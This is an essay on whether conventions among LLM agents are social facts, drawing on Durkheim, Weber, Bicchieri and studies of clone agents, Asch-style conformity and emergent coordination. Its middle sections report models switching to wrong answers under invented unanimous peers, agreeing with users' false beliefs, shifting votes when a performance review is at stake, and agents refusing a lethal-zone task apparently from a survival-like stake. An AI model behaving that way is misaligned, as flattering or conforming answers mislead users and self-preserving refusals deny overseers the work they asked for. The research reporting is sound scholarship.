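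A more direct way to separate the two influences is to take identical copies of an agent and let only some of them interact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, did this with groups of eight agents running on a Qwen3 model. Each agent received a private brief about how to divide a budget. The agents in some groups then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while those in other groups did not talk. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after this stage.

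The answers shifted more in the groups that talked. Summed across five personality traits, the extra shift was 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait. The briefs were the same in both conditions, so neither they nor the shared training can explain the difference.

But the agents that talked had also written a lot of text. In another condition, agents with the same briefs wrote about as much on their own. Their answers shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of the inactive agents, about three quarters of the effect of talking. The remaining gap between talking and writing alone was small enough to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues are right that copies stop being interchangeable once they have interacted, but most of the change they measured did not require a partner. These figures also measure only how far each agent moved; the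 researchers assessed separately whether the agents grew more alike.

### Conformity to an imaginary group

An agent may also enter an interaction already inclined to go along with others. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room has given it. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted the experiment for four families of small models: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

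The researchers first asked a model factual questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then presented each question again as part of a conversation in which one to nine invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. Every model sometimes switched to that answer, and more participants generally meant more switching. When the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, the accuracy of the Llama model they tested hardly changed, so the effect depended on unanimity, not just on the presence of a conversation. Models conformed more when they had initially been less confident. Across 57 school and university subjects, the Llama model also conformed more in those where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity.

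Zhu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. Tuning reduced conformity in all four families, by a lot in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only a little in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions conformed little. In a related test, a user mentioned a wrong belief along with the question. The base version of Llama 3 8B agreed with it 63.2 per cent of the time and the tuned version 25.2 per cent. Conformity in these models seems to come mainly from learning to predict human text, whereas the tendency to repeat successes in the letter game seems to come more from tuning.

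The effect of the number of peers varies between studies. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one measure of conformity for Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six to three. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested conformed, but that ten peers often had no more influence than five. Those models hardly conformed when the peers' answer was far from their own.

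Some of the apparent conformity in Zhu and colleagues' results may be a reaction to repeated text rather than to other people. When the researchers replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially. The model had the same information about the group but saw the answer fewer times.

People conform for at least two reasons. In informational conformity, they take others' answers as evidence about what is correct. In normative conformity, they want to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Zhu and colleagues could not separate the two because most of their questions had correct answers.

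In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on a question with no correct answer, whether a group of 20 should display an apple or a banana in a room. Before the vote, they told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other. They changed a sentence or two to vary what was at stake socially, and ran each version 120 times on six models.

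| What the researchers told the model | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The group will see its name and vote | 4 of 6 |
| The named vote will also count in its performance review | 5 of 6 |
| It will go on working with these colleagues after the named vote | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and noted its colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |

The last row tests informational conformity and the others test normative conformity. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the changes. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but conformed much more when the vote affected its performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time the ballot was named, so the prospect of working together again could not raise its score.

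Repetition of the colleagues' stated preferences cannot easily explain these results, because those preferences stayed the same when the ballot changed from secret to named. But the 120 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Bito et al. set the randomness of most models to zero or close to it, so repeated runs would give nearly the same output. The results show how each model responded to a particular wording, and another wording might change them.

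The researchers also found that the two kinds of conformity changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B in different directions, especially in the earlier layers. They suggest that different mechanisms may be involved. This is hard to judge, because the prompts contained different sentences and would have produced different activity anyway.

Neither study involved a real group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) provides some evidence that the tendency carries over to agents that do interact. The study measured how strongly an agent follows the current majority (the majority force) and the agent's built-in bias towards one opinion. For three models in groups of 20 to 500, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink. Other agents' opinions therefore mattered more in larger groups,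 relative to the bias each agent brought from training.

### Emulated regularities and emulated stakes

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes the term "emulated regularity" for what Zhu and colleagues observed: a human pattern that a model reproduces from training although no group of models has maintained it. The argument depends on social maintenance, in which members of a group keep a pattern going by how they react when others follow it or depart from it. The model's fellow participants were lines of text that could not react to anything it did, whereas Asch's participants sat in a room with people who could think less of them.

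Anagnou and Salge suggest that an emulated stake leads a model to conform even when nobody can reward or punish it. A stake is something an agent acts as if it cares about, so others can influence the agent by affecting that thing. An emulated stake comes from training. People often write about fitting in, being judged and losing face, and a model that learns to predict their writing may act as though agreement mattered to it too. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

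They contrast such stakes with the stakes researchers supply in the prompt. In the letter game, the agents played for points because the instructions told them to, so the experiment shows little about what they would treat as important without a score. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to answer from its own knowledge, so any stake in agreeing must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.

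Anagnou and Salge suggest that agents in a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) may have had something like a stake in survival. The agents learned only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required them to cross a lethal zone, GPT-4o's compliance fell to 33 per cent. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to death's negative associations in human writing, but they consider this evidence weaker than the evidence for conformity.

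The evidence that models conform because they have a stake in agreement is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' findings could also be explained by models following the majority because they are uncertain or sensitive to repetition. Bito and colleagues' findings fit the idea better, since some models changed their vote depending on who would see it. Such a stake could become the basis of a real norm if the other participants were agents that could respond to disagreement.

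### Fine-tuning as social maintenance

One might object that models have already been through social maintenance. Developers fine-tune them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's responses and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Rewarding people for conforming is a recognised form of social maintenance, and the objection is that rewarding a model should count too.

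Anagnou and Salge agree that fine-tuning is an unusual kind of social maintenance. Someone who trains a dog with treats uses the dog's existing desire for food. A developer who fine-tunes a model designs the reward, and so also creates the model's stake in it. After training, the reward is gone, but the model keeps a learned tendency to act as though pleasing people mattered. People maintained the pattern during training, but the deployed agents that display it have not maintained it among themselves.

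The comparison with the dog is a weaker argument than the last point. Anagnou and Salge say elsewhere that the origin of a stake does not matter, only whether others can affect it. By that standard, it matters little that the developer created the stake. The deciding factor is which group maintains the pattern. Anagnou and Salge acknowledge that agents maintain a pattern among themselves even during training if they learn together and each one's actions change the others' rewards.

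Developers can also retrain a model after users complain about it. People may therefore retain social control over the behaviour of successive versions, but that control does not make the behaviour a norm among the agents.

### What inheritance does to a social fact

An inherited pattern can still be a social fact. Durkheim learned his duties through education and spoke a language that existed before he was born. If patterns inherited from an earlier society didn't count, hardly any human custom would be a social fact.

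It also matters little that the agents may have been trained on texts about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg themselves point out that research affects people too. They cite a 1991 study by John Carter and Michael Irons as evidence that economics students are more likely than others to behave as theory predicts in experimental games. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that the concepts of social science become part of the practices they describe and change them. A group of economics students can still form a convention, and they cannot tell from the theory which one it will be.

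The more important difference between people and models comes after they learn a norm. Anagnou and Salge consider children who pick up a norm by imitation when nobody enforces it any longer. The children still belong to the community that once enforced it, and its members could do so again. People's concern for acceptance also persists because parents, friends and colleagues keep responding to what they do. A model has learned from the writing of such communities, but the agents it interacts with have never been able to enforce what it learned.

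This counts against reading conformity towards invented participants as a social fact. Copies of a model may all conform in the same way, but a copy that doesn't conform meets no resistance. The pattern is general among the copies without being collective, much as eating and sleeping are general among people. The shared letter is a better candidate for a social fact, because an agent that departs from it loses points when its partner keeps to it. The agent's readiness to match others may come from training, but the pressure to use this particular letter comes from the other agents' choices.

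## Whether a group pattern is something over and above its members

If the pressure to use a letter comes from the other agents' choices, perhaps one could describe everything agent by agent, without mentioning the group. Durkheim thought such a description always leaves something out. He had two main arguments, one from statistics and one from chemistry.

### Stable rates and changing members

The statistical argument comes from Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897). A society's suicide rate changes little from year to year, although different people die each year and most of them never knew of one another. The population of Paris turned over quickly, yet the city's share of French suicides stayed about the same. An army replaces its soldiers within a few years, but the military suicide rate changed only slowly. Durkheim concluded that if a way of life stays the same while the people who practise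 it change, "it cannot derive its entire reality from them".

He considered the reply that people pass customs on to their children, pupils and friends, so continuity requires no collective force. He conceded that this might explain how an idea survives, but argued that it could not explain why the number of deaths stays steady from year to year. Nobody learns from last year's population how many deaths there should be this year. If each death inspired later ones, the total would stay steady only if each inspired, on average, exactly one death a year later.

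Durkheim underestimated how steady a total can be without any coordination. Suppose that each of 38 million people, roughly the population of France at the time, has an independent annual chance of suicide of 150 in a million, his figure for France. The expected total is 5,700. Chance typically moves such a total by about its square root, here 75, or 1.3 per cent. Independent events therefore produce steady totals whenever the underlying probability is steady. This doesn't explain why the probability is steady, or why it was only about half as high in England. Durkheim made a similar point against people who thought that the same misfortunes recur every year, since they would still have to explain why each country has its own regular number of them.

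His argument also depends on the members being different from one another. Copies of one language model are alike, so if a researcher replaced every agent with a fresh copy and 60 per cent still preferred the letter A, their shared training would be enough to explain it. For copies, it is more useful to keep the members the same and see whether the pattern changes. Identical agents can settle on different letters in different runs of the letter game, and the difference must come from what happened between them, because they were the same at the start of each run.

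The argument from chemistry appears in the preface to the second edition of the *Rules*. Durkheim wrote that copper, tin and lead are soft, but the bronze made from them is hard. A living cell contains only chemical particles, none of which is alive. He thought that society likewise consists only of individuals, yet produces phenomena that reside in the whole.

Hardly anyone disputes that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but the parts may still explain those properties. Metallurgists explain the hardness of bronze by the way tin atoms distort the regular arrangement of the copper atoms, which makes it harder for layers of metal to slide past one another. This explanation involves only atoms and their arrangement. One can call it a reduction to the parts or insist that the arrangement belongs to the whole.

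### Explaining the group through its members

Weber started from individuals because only they have motives an observer can understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the economist Friedrich Hayek adopted this reasoning. He argued that a correlation between the first frost and the price of wheat makes no sense until someone explains what buyers and sellers do after a poor harvest. Hayek also described how a path forms in a wood. The first walker takes the easiest route and makes it slightly easier for the next, and repeated walks eventually form a path that nobody planned. The path guides later walkers much as the shared letter guides later agents, and it was made entirely by individual walks.

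In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins defended a stricter version of the view. He called an explanation that links inflation to unemployment "half-way", and reserved "rock-bottom" for explanations in terms of individuals. Lars Udehn, a historian of the doctrine, objects that being able to explain something through individuals does not oblige anyone to do so, especially when a half-way explanation serves the purpose.

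Stopping an explanation at the individual is harder to justify when the individuals are LLM agents. If they have no motives to understand, Weber's reason for stopping there doesn't apply. And if smaller parts always make for better explanations, researchers should continue below the agent to the numbers inside the model, and then to the chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* calls this the argument from explanatory regress. A complete list of the numbers computed by 24 copies of a model would be a poor explanation of why they all say Q. A higher-level account of what they remember and whom they met would be much better.

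The sociologist James Coleman drew the best-known picture of an individualist explanation. He introduced it in 1986, according to Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, and it became popular after a 1998 anthology on social mechanisms used a modified version. The explanation has three steps:

1. A social condition shapes individuals' beliefs, desires and opportunities.
2. The individuals act on them.
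3. Their actions combine, whether or not anyone intended it, into a new social condition.

The diagram has society at the top and individuals at the bottom, with arrows running down, across and up again, roughly in the shape of a boat. In a standard example, the Protestant ethic gave people certain values, those values led them to behave differently in economic life, and this behaviour added up to capitalism.

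Coleman's own illustration was a simulation game. *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (Daniel Little, 2012) describes such a game as having roles that give the players their goals, rules about what they may do, and rules about how each move affects the others. The letter game fits this description closely. The share of agents using each letter determines what an agent is likely to hear, the agent's record leads it to name a letter, and the agents' combined choices produce the new shares. Flint and colleagues' equation for very large groups expresses the same three steps mathematically.

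The diagram has only two levels, which Little considers unrealistic. In *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat* (2012), he places the merchant networks of seventeenth-century London between the world trading system and one captain's dealings with his investors. The clustered networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied have a middle level too, since each neighbourhood could keep its own letter.

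### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is emergent if it arises from interaction among the parts. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a weak form of emergence. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but nobody can derive it except by simulating what happens step by step. His favourite example was the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off depending on its eight neighbours. The rules fit in a few lines, yet there is no general shortcut for working out whether a given starting pattern will die out.

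Strong emergence is the much bolder claim that a whole can have causal powers that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. Someone who knew all of these and had unlimited computing power still could not predict what the whole does. Bedau thought strong emergence was logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic".

A group can have a pattern that is not even weakly emergent. Take the simple agents described earlier, which remember one letter and, if it is Q, say M by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The share using Q follows the equation dx/dt = −0.01x, and the solution is

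x(t) = x(0)e^(−0.01t).

This formula gives the share at any later time without calculating the times in between. In a real group of 24 agents, however, the winning letter can depend on who meets whom. The only known way to work out the result from those details is to follow the meetings, so the convention is weakly emergent as far as anyone can tell.

Nothing in these experiments points to strong emergence. Flint and colleagues' simulations used only the agents' individual dispositions and a rule for pairing them. The simulations matched the live groups, which they should not have done if the groups had some further power of their own.

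In 1999 Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, argued that to explain a pattern, a researcher has to "grow" it in a simulation. This means specifying some agents, their rules and their surroundings, then running the model to see whether the pattern appears. Epstein thought researchers also need evidence about the agents when different rules produce the same pattern, so that they can choose between those rules. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert provided such evidence by comparing a rule based on expectations with one based on past rewards.

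Experiments with LLM agents meet Epstein's standard in an unusual way, because the researcher does not know the rules the agents follow. In an ordinary agent-based model the researcher writes those rules, but LLM agents acquire theirs in training. When a convention emerges among LLM agents, the experiment shows that such agents are enough to produce it, but not which of their features matter or whether something like the convention was already in the model.

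### A thought experiment: replacing the members one at a time

Imagine 24 agents that choose between the names Q and M. Each keeps a record of the names its last five partners used and says whichever occurs more often, tossing a coin if neither has a majority. At the start, every record contains five Qs. From time to time an experimenter replaces one agent with a copy whose record is empty, leaving enough time between replacements for every agent to have several meetings.

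The newcomer chooses between Q and M at random, so it may say M. Its partner then has four Qs and one M on record and goes on saying Q. The newcomer has now heard one Q, so it says Q in every later meeting. After 24 replacements, none of the original agents is left, and the whole population still says Q. If the experimenter had replaced all 24 at once, every record would have been empty, and Q would have had no better chance than M.

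Scientific fields come close to this in real life. In *Scale-Free Identity*, Lietz (2016) studied 25,760 articles on social networks published between 1916 and 2012 and found that words stayed in use longer, on average, than authors stayed active. Finding out whether newcomers to real groups of LLM agents adapt in the same way requires evidence from the platforms where those agents meet.

An individualist can explain the persistence of Q as a chain of meetings between pairs of agents, in which each newcomer picked up the name from partners that had picked it up from earlier partners. Durkheim's objection to such explanations doesn't apply here, because it was about numbers and these agents pass on a name. He conceded that personal transmission might explain how something like a name survives.

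His harder case, a rate that persists, has a counterpart in the groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, where each agent sees everyone's current choice. The population is steady when the share choosing option A equals the probability that the next agent chooses it:

½(1 + m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], and therefore m = tanh(βm).

Here m is again the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, and β is how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 1.2, one solution is m ≈ 0.66, which means about 83 per cent choose A. A large group that has reached this point will stay close to it even if an experimenter keeps replacing the members. No agent aims at 83 per cent or learned the figure from a predecessor.

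So a number can persist because of how each agent reacts to the rest, without anyone transmitting it and without a force beyond the members. Durkheim might have accepted the calculation and taken it as support for his own view, since he held that association is itself a cause, and agents that could not see one another would have no such rate. But the example shows that he was wrong to infer that only an "impersonal cause which transcends all individual cases" could keep the number constant.

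### Multiple realisation and the exclusion argument

R. Keith Sawyer, who works on social emergence, defends a position between the two sides that he calls nonreductive individualism. He grants that only individuals exist but denies that statements about society can always be translated into laws about individuals. His main argument is multiple realisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sawyer points out that very different arrangements of people can make up a church. A reduction would need a law connecting "church" with one description of individuals. If the list of possible arrangements is open-ended and they have nothing else in common, no such description exists.

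The imaginary population shows why that last condition matters. Every agent will say Q next if each agent's record of five names contains at least three Qs. Sixteen different records qualify, so the 24 agents can meet this requirement in 16²⁴ ways, or about 8 followed by 28 zeros. But one short phrase about individuals, "each record contains more Qs than Ms", covers every case, so the reduction succeeds for this population.

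Sawyer's argument is stronger for the general idea of a convention. Lewis's telephone callers had a convention because of what they expected of one another, LLM agents have one because of a few lines of text, and agents in the minimal naming game have one because of lists of words. It is hard to find a description of the members that fits all three cases, except that they coordinate in one of several possible ways, and that description is already about the group.

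Even if social properties are irreducible, they may have no effects. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this problem, the exclusion argument, about mind and brain, and it also applies to groups. Whether a population shares Q depends entirely on what its members have stored. Those records are enough to make the newcomer's partners say Q, and this is enough to make the newcomer say it too. That leaves nothing for the shared convention to cause, so it is either identical to the members' records or a by-product of them with no effects.

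Christian List and Kai Spiekermann answer that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. Suppose the population had shared Q with slightly different records. The newcomer would still have adopted Q, so the exact records did not make the difference. If the population had shared M instead, the newcomer would have adopted M, so the convention did make the difference. As an example, List and Spiekermann suggest that the Copenhagen climate summit, with so many parties and no common interest, would still have failed if the individual delegates had been somewhat different.

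This reply works only for people who accept that view of causation. It also leaves out the names that the newcomer's first few partners happened to say, which are a possible cause distinct from both the exact records and the convention. A newcomer whose first partners all said Q would have started with Q even in a population that mostly said M. The convention matters because it makes the first partners almost certain to say the same name.

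Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer an account that fits this better. In their example, crime rises after unemployment does. An explanation that identifies the people who lost their jobs and turned to crime shows how the rise came about. The explanation that cites unemployment also shows that others would have done much the same if those people had not. Similarly, a list of meetings shows which agents passed Q on to the newcomer, while the convention shows that the newcomer would have learned Q from almost anyone. Both explanations are true, but someone with only the list would not know that the outcome was close to inevitable.

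### How a group pattern reaches its members

Downward causation is the influence of a group-level pattern on the members who make it up. In the letter game, this influence works entirely through partners, because an agent sees only the next letter from a partner and never the population as a whole. Hayek said much the same of markets, where people respond to the prices they pay rather than to the inflation rate.

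Dave Elder-Vass, a critical realist, argues that organised groups can influence their members in a stronger way. A string quartet can play in harmony, which none of its players can do alone. A boss can dismiss an employee only because of the way the firm is organised. In *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010), Elder-Vass extends this idea to the norm circle, his term for the set of people committed to endorsing and enforcing a particular norm. Someone who frowns at a queue-jumper knows that the others in the circle back them, so the circle makes people more likely to conform than its members would if each acted on a private preference.

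Elder-Vass distinguishes the actual norm circle from the one a person imagines. Zhu and colleagues' models, which yielded to invented participants, were somewhat like a person who has an imagined circle but no actual one. The letter game had neither kind of circle, because its agents could not endorse or enforce a letter.

An individualist will say that a norm circle's power is just the power of its members plus the relations between them. Elder-Vass agrees that members and relations explain the power, but he counts the relations as part of the whole. Evidence will not settle this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about whether roles and norms belong to individuals or to society. Ylikoski, in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, calls the controversy "notoriously unfruitful" and proposes giving up some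 of its assumptions.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, who modelled agents with explicit beliefs and goals, asked the more practical question of how a group pattern gets into its members' minds. They called this process "immergence", the counterpart of emergence. Walkers can follow a path through a wood without ever thinking about other walkers. In immergence, by contrast, an agent recognises that a norm is in force, comes to believe that it ought to act accordingly, and may make compliance one of its goals. Such an agent could follow the norm even where it has nobody to copy.

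For an LLM agent, "mind" here can mean just the text the agent receives and what the model does with it. Even in this minimal sense, immergence does not occur in the letter game, because nothing in the agents' text referred to a group. De Marzo's agents did receive the state of the whole group, but as a list of its members' choices, not as a rule.

### Measuring emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to check or dispute their claims. They propose a test based on information theory, in which a system counts as emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about some relevant outcome that none of them carries alone.

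Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X₁ and X₂ be what two agents do now, and Y a later state of their group. The information that the two agents together carry about Y divides into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent. If two agents always do the same thing and the group follows, an observer needs to watch only one of them. Unique information is available from only one agent, as when the group follows one agent and the other acts at random. Synergistic information is available only to an observer who knows what both agents did.

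Lewis's interrupted telephone call is an example of pure synergy. Suppose that each caller independently rings back half the time, and that the conversation resumes if exactly one of them does, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. If we know only what one caller did, the chance that the conversation resumes is still one half, so each caller's action alone carries zero bits of information about the outcome. Once we know what both did, we know the outcome for certain, so the two actions together carry one bit, all of it synergistic.

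Most cases are mixed, and the division then depends on the method. Suppose that two agents must both push for a door to open, and each pushes half the time. Together they carry 0.81 bits of information about whether it opens. Riedl and Rosas use one method on this example and get 0.31 bits of synergy. Another method they describe sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that each agent carries alone, which gives 0.5 bits of synergy. They acknowledge that no method is best for every purpose, and that researchers also have to decide what counts as a part, which outcome matters and how far ahead to look.

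The number of terms grows so fast with the number of parts that a full calculation is impractical for six or more. In larger groups researchers fall back on pairs or triplets of agents, or on a summary such as

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V is some measure of the whole group and the sum runs over its members. A positive score means that the group measure predicts its own future better than the members' separate predictions added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because information that several members share gets subtracted several times.

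### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to a guessing game. Each of ten agents picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether their total was "too high" or "too low". They did not know how many others were playing or what the others had guessed.

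Agents do badly in this game if they all behave alike. If all ten search in the same way, they always guess the same number, so their total is always a multiple of ten. For most targets, the total will keep jumping between too high and too low. To hit a target of 94, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised the agents to start by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt kept the personas and told the agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guess "to complement the group". One agent with this prompt reasoned that if others went for 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

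The three prompts led to similar rates of success with GPT-4.1. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, in roughly 100 groups per condition, and the share of groups that found the number was as follows:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
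| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Success was more common with personas in all four models. Adding the instruction to think about others increased it further only in Llama 3.1 70B, and by just two points.

The prompts had a clearer effect on how the agents behaved. With GPT-4.1, the persona prompt led more groups than the plain prompt to develop lasting differences between members, such as some agents consistently guessing low. A third prompt, which also had agents think about one another, produced such differences in still more groups. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This figure was about zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive with the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the new order came mainly from agents aligning in pairs.

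The evidence for synergy itself is less consistent. In the test for pairs, 37 per cent of the plain groups, 44 per cent of the persona groups and only 18 per cent of the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy. A stricter analysis sorted the guesses into three sizes instead of two and removed the pattern that simple independent searchers would produce. In that analysis, only the groups told to think about others gave a significant result (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the stricter test because it isolates coordination between agents. That is reasonable, but the ranking of the three conditions depends on which analysis is used.

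On the summary score S, about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. Riedl's argument that all three conditions show emergence on this score relies on tests that pool the groups. These gave very strong results overall, but a weaker one for the third prompt (p = 0.02 after correction for bias). The pooled tests suggest a small effect across many groups, but they do not show that any particular group is emergent.

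Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would succeed, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who differ from one another and also work towards the same goal, as research on human teams has found.

Unlike agents in the letter game, which see their partner but never the group, Riedl's agents see only the group's result. Some Qwen3 agents were told "too low" after guessing 8 and "too high" after guessing 9, failed to see that the others' guesses must have changed, and reasoned in circles until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess when in doubt. A fact about the whole group had reached these agents without their seeing any other individual, which is about as direct as downward causation gets in such experiments. Even so, the feedback was only a comparison between the target and the sum of ten guesses.

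### Synergy, constraint and norms

Riedl writes that the third prompt turned a collection of individuals into a collective. This cannot mean that the group became something beyond its members in Durkheim's sense. The measures compare the whole group with its members taken one at a time or in small sets, and anyone who knows all ten guesses knows the group's error exactly. Individualists have never claimed that one can understand a group by looking at each member in isolation, so a positive score does not contradict their position.

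Synergy describes how well some observations predict others while everyone behaves as usual, so it doesn't show that a group constrains anyone either. To find constraint, a researcher would have to make one agent depart from the pattern and see whether it loses something or meets resistance. Riedl and Rosas warn that observed synergy does not support a causal conclusion, and they recommend experiments that change or remove a part. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment shows that their wording changed how the groups behaved, but not that the groups held their members to a role. Riedl and Rosas also describe synergy as fragile because the failure of a single part can destroy it, whereas Durkheim expected a social fact to withstand one person's deviation.

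Synergy is even further from being a norm, because it can exist without any obligation. Two coins and a lamp wired to light up when they land on different sides have one bit of synergy. Riedl similarly notes that simple processes of contagion can produce synergy without sophisticated thought. The agents in the third condition did adopt complementary roles, but the prompt had told them to, and no agent could see whether another was playing its role or object if it wasn't.

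A group can also have a norm without synergy. Once the residents of Oberlin had settled that the original caller rings back, and everyone did so every time, the result of an interrupted call was certain. Information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. If nothing varies, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so every term in the decomposition is zero, and a population that always follows its convention gets the same score as one without a convention.

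## How expectations and sanctions keep a norm in place

A population that always uses the same letter may do so only because the letter earns points. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm also depends on what people believe about one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person prefers to follow a rule in a certain kind of situation, on condition that they hold two beliefs:

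1. an empirical expectation, that enough people in the group follow the rule in such situations;
2. a normative expectation, that enough people in the group expect them to follow it too.

A person may follow a norm because they believe that enough other people follow it, and sometimes also because they believe that others may punish a breach. Without these beliefs, the same person may ignore the norm. For example, if a large band of thieves settled in an honest community, the residents would stop expecting honesty and would soon see no reason to be honest themselves. How many people are enough depends on the norm and on the person.

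A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, so it can be mistaken. In a 1972 study, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they thought only half of other landlords would. Mistakes like this can keep a norm in place even when few people support it.

Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) tested whether such expectations affect behaviour. One player proposed how to share $10, and the other could accept or refuse. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair. Proposers chose the coin flip most often when responders knew about the option and could see whether the proposer had used it. When responders did not know the option existed, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin flip. When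 responders knew about the option but could not tell whether the proposer had used it, proposers most often kept $8. The same people played under all three conditions, so their idea of fairness alone cannot explain the differences.

Agents in the letter game may have something like empirical expectations, but nothing in their prompt suggests that a partner thinks they ought to use a particular letter.

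In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects to any definition of norms in terms of individuals' attitudes. Philosophers introduced the idea of a social norm to acknowledge that relationships shape people's choices, and Lawless argues that theories like Bicchieri's put individual attitudes first again.

### A fine that changes the game

Following a convention is usually in a person's own interest. Norms often ask people to act against their immediate interest, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a player's points depend on both choices:

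| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Each player gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

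Now suppose that anyone who cooperates also fines a defecting partner 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 points for cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither player imposes a fine and a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 point to 0.

The better choice now depends on what a player expects the other to do. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so cooperating is better when q is greater than ½. With a fine of 5 points, q would need to exceed only ¼. Players need an empirical expectation that others will cooperate even when there is a fine, because only cooperators impose it.

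Bicchieri makes the stronger claim that a norm can change what people prefer. Someone who believes that a norm of cooperation is in force ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, exploiting a cooperator third, and being exploited last. They may do so because they fear punishment or because they accept the other person's expectation as legitimate. A fine of between 4 and 5 points would produce the same ranking, so an observer who saw only the players' choices could not tell whether someone respected the norm or wanted to avoid the fine.

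### Who pays for the punishment?

So far, cooperators have lost nothing by imposing the fine. If they lose 1 point each time they impose it, a cooperator who meets a defector ends up with −1 if they fine the defector and 0 if they don't. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who never punish can exploit. If the punishers stop punishing, agents can once more gain by defecting.

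In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups solve this problem with a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who do not punish. In his model, a person loses 2 points by punishing someone and 9 by being punished. Punishing a cheat is therefore the better choice if the chance of being punished for leniency is greater than 2 in 9, or about 22 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only moves the problem up a level, because enforcing the metanorm is also a burden on whoever does it. That burden never quite disappears, though it shrinks at each level, because if nearly everyone punishes cheats, there are few lenient people left to punish.

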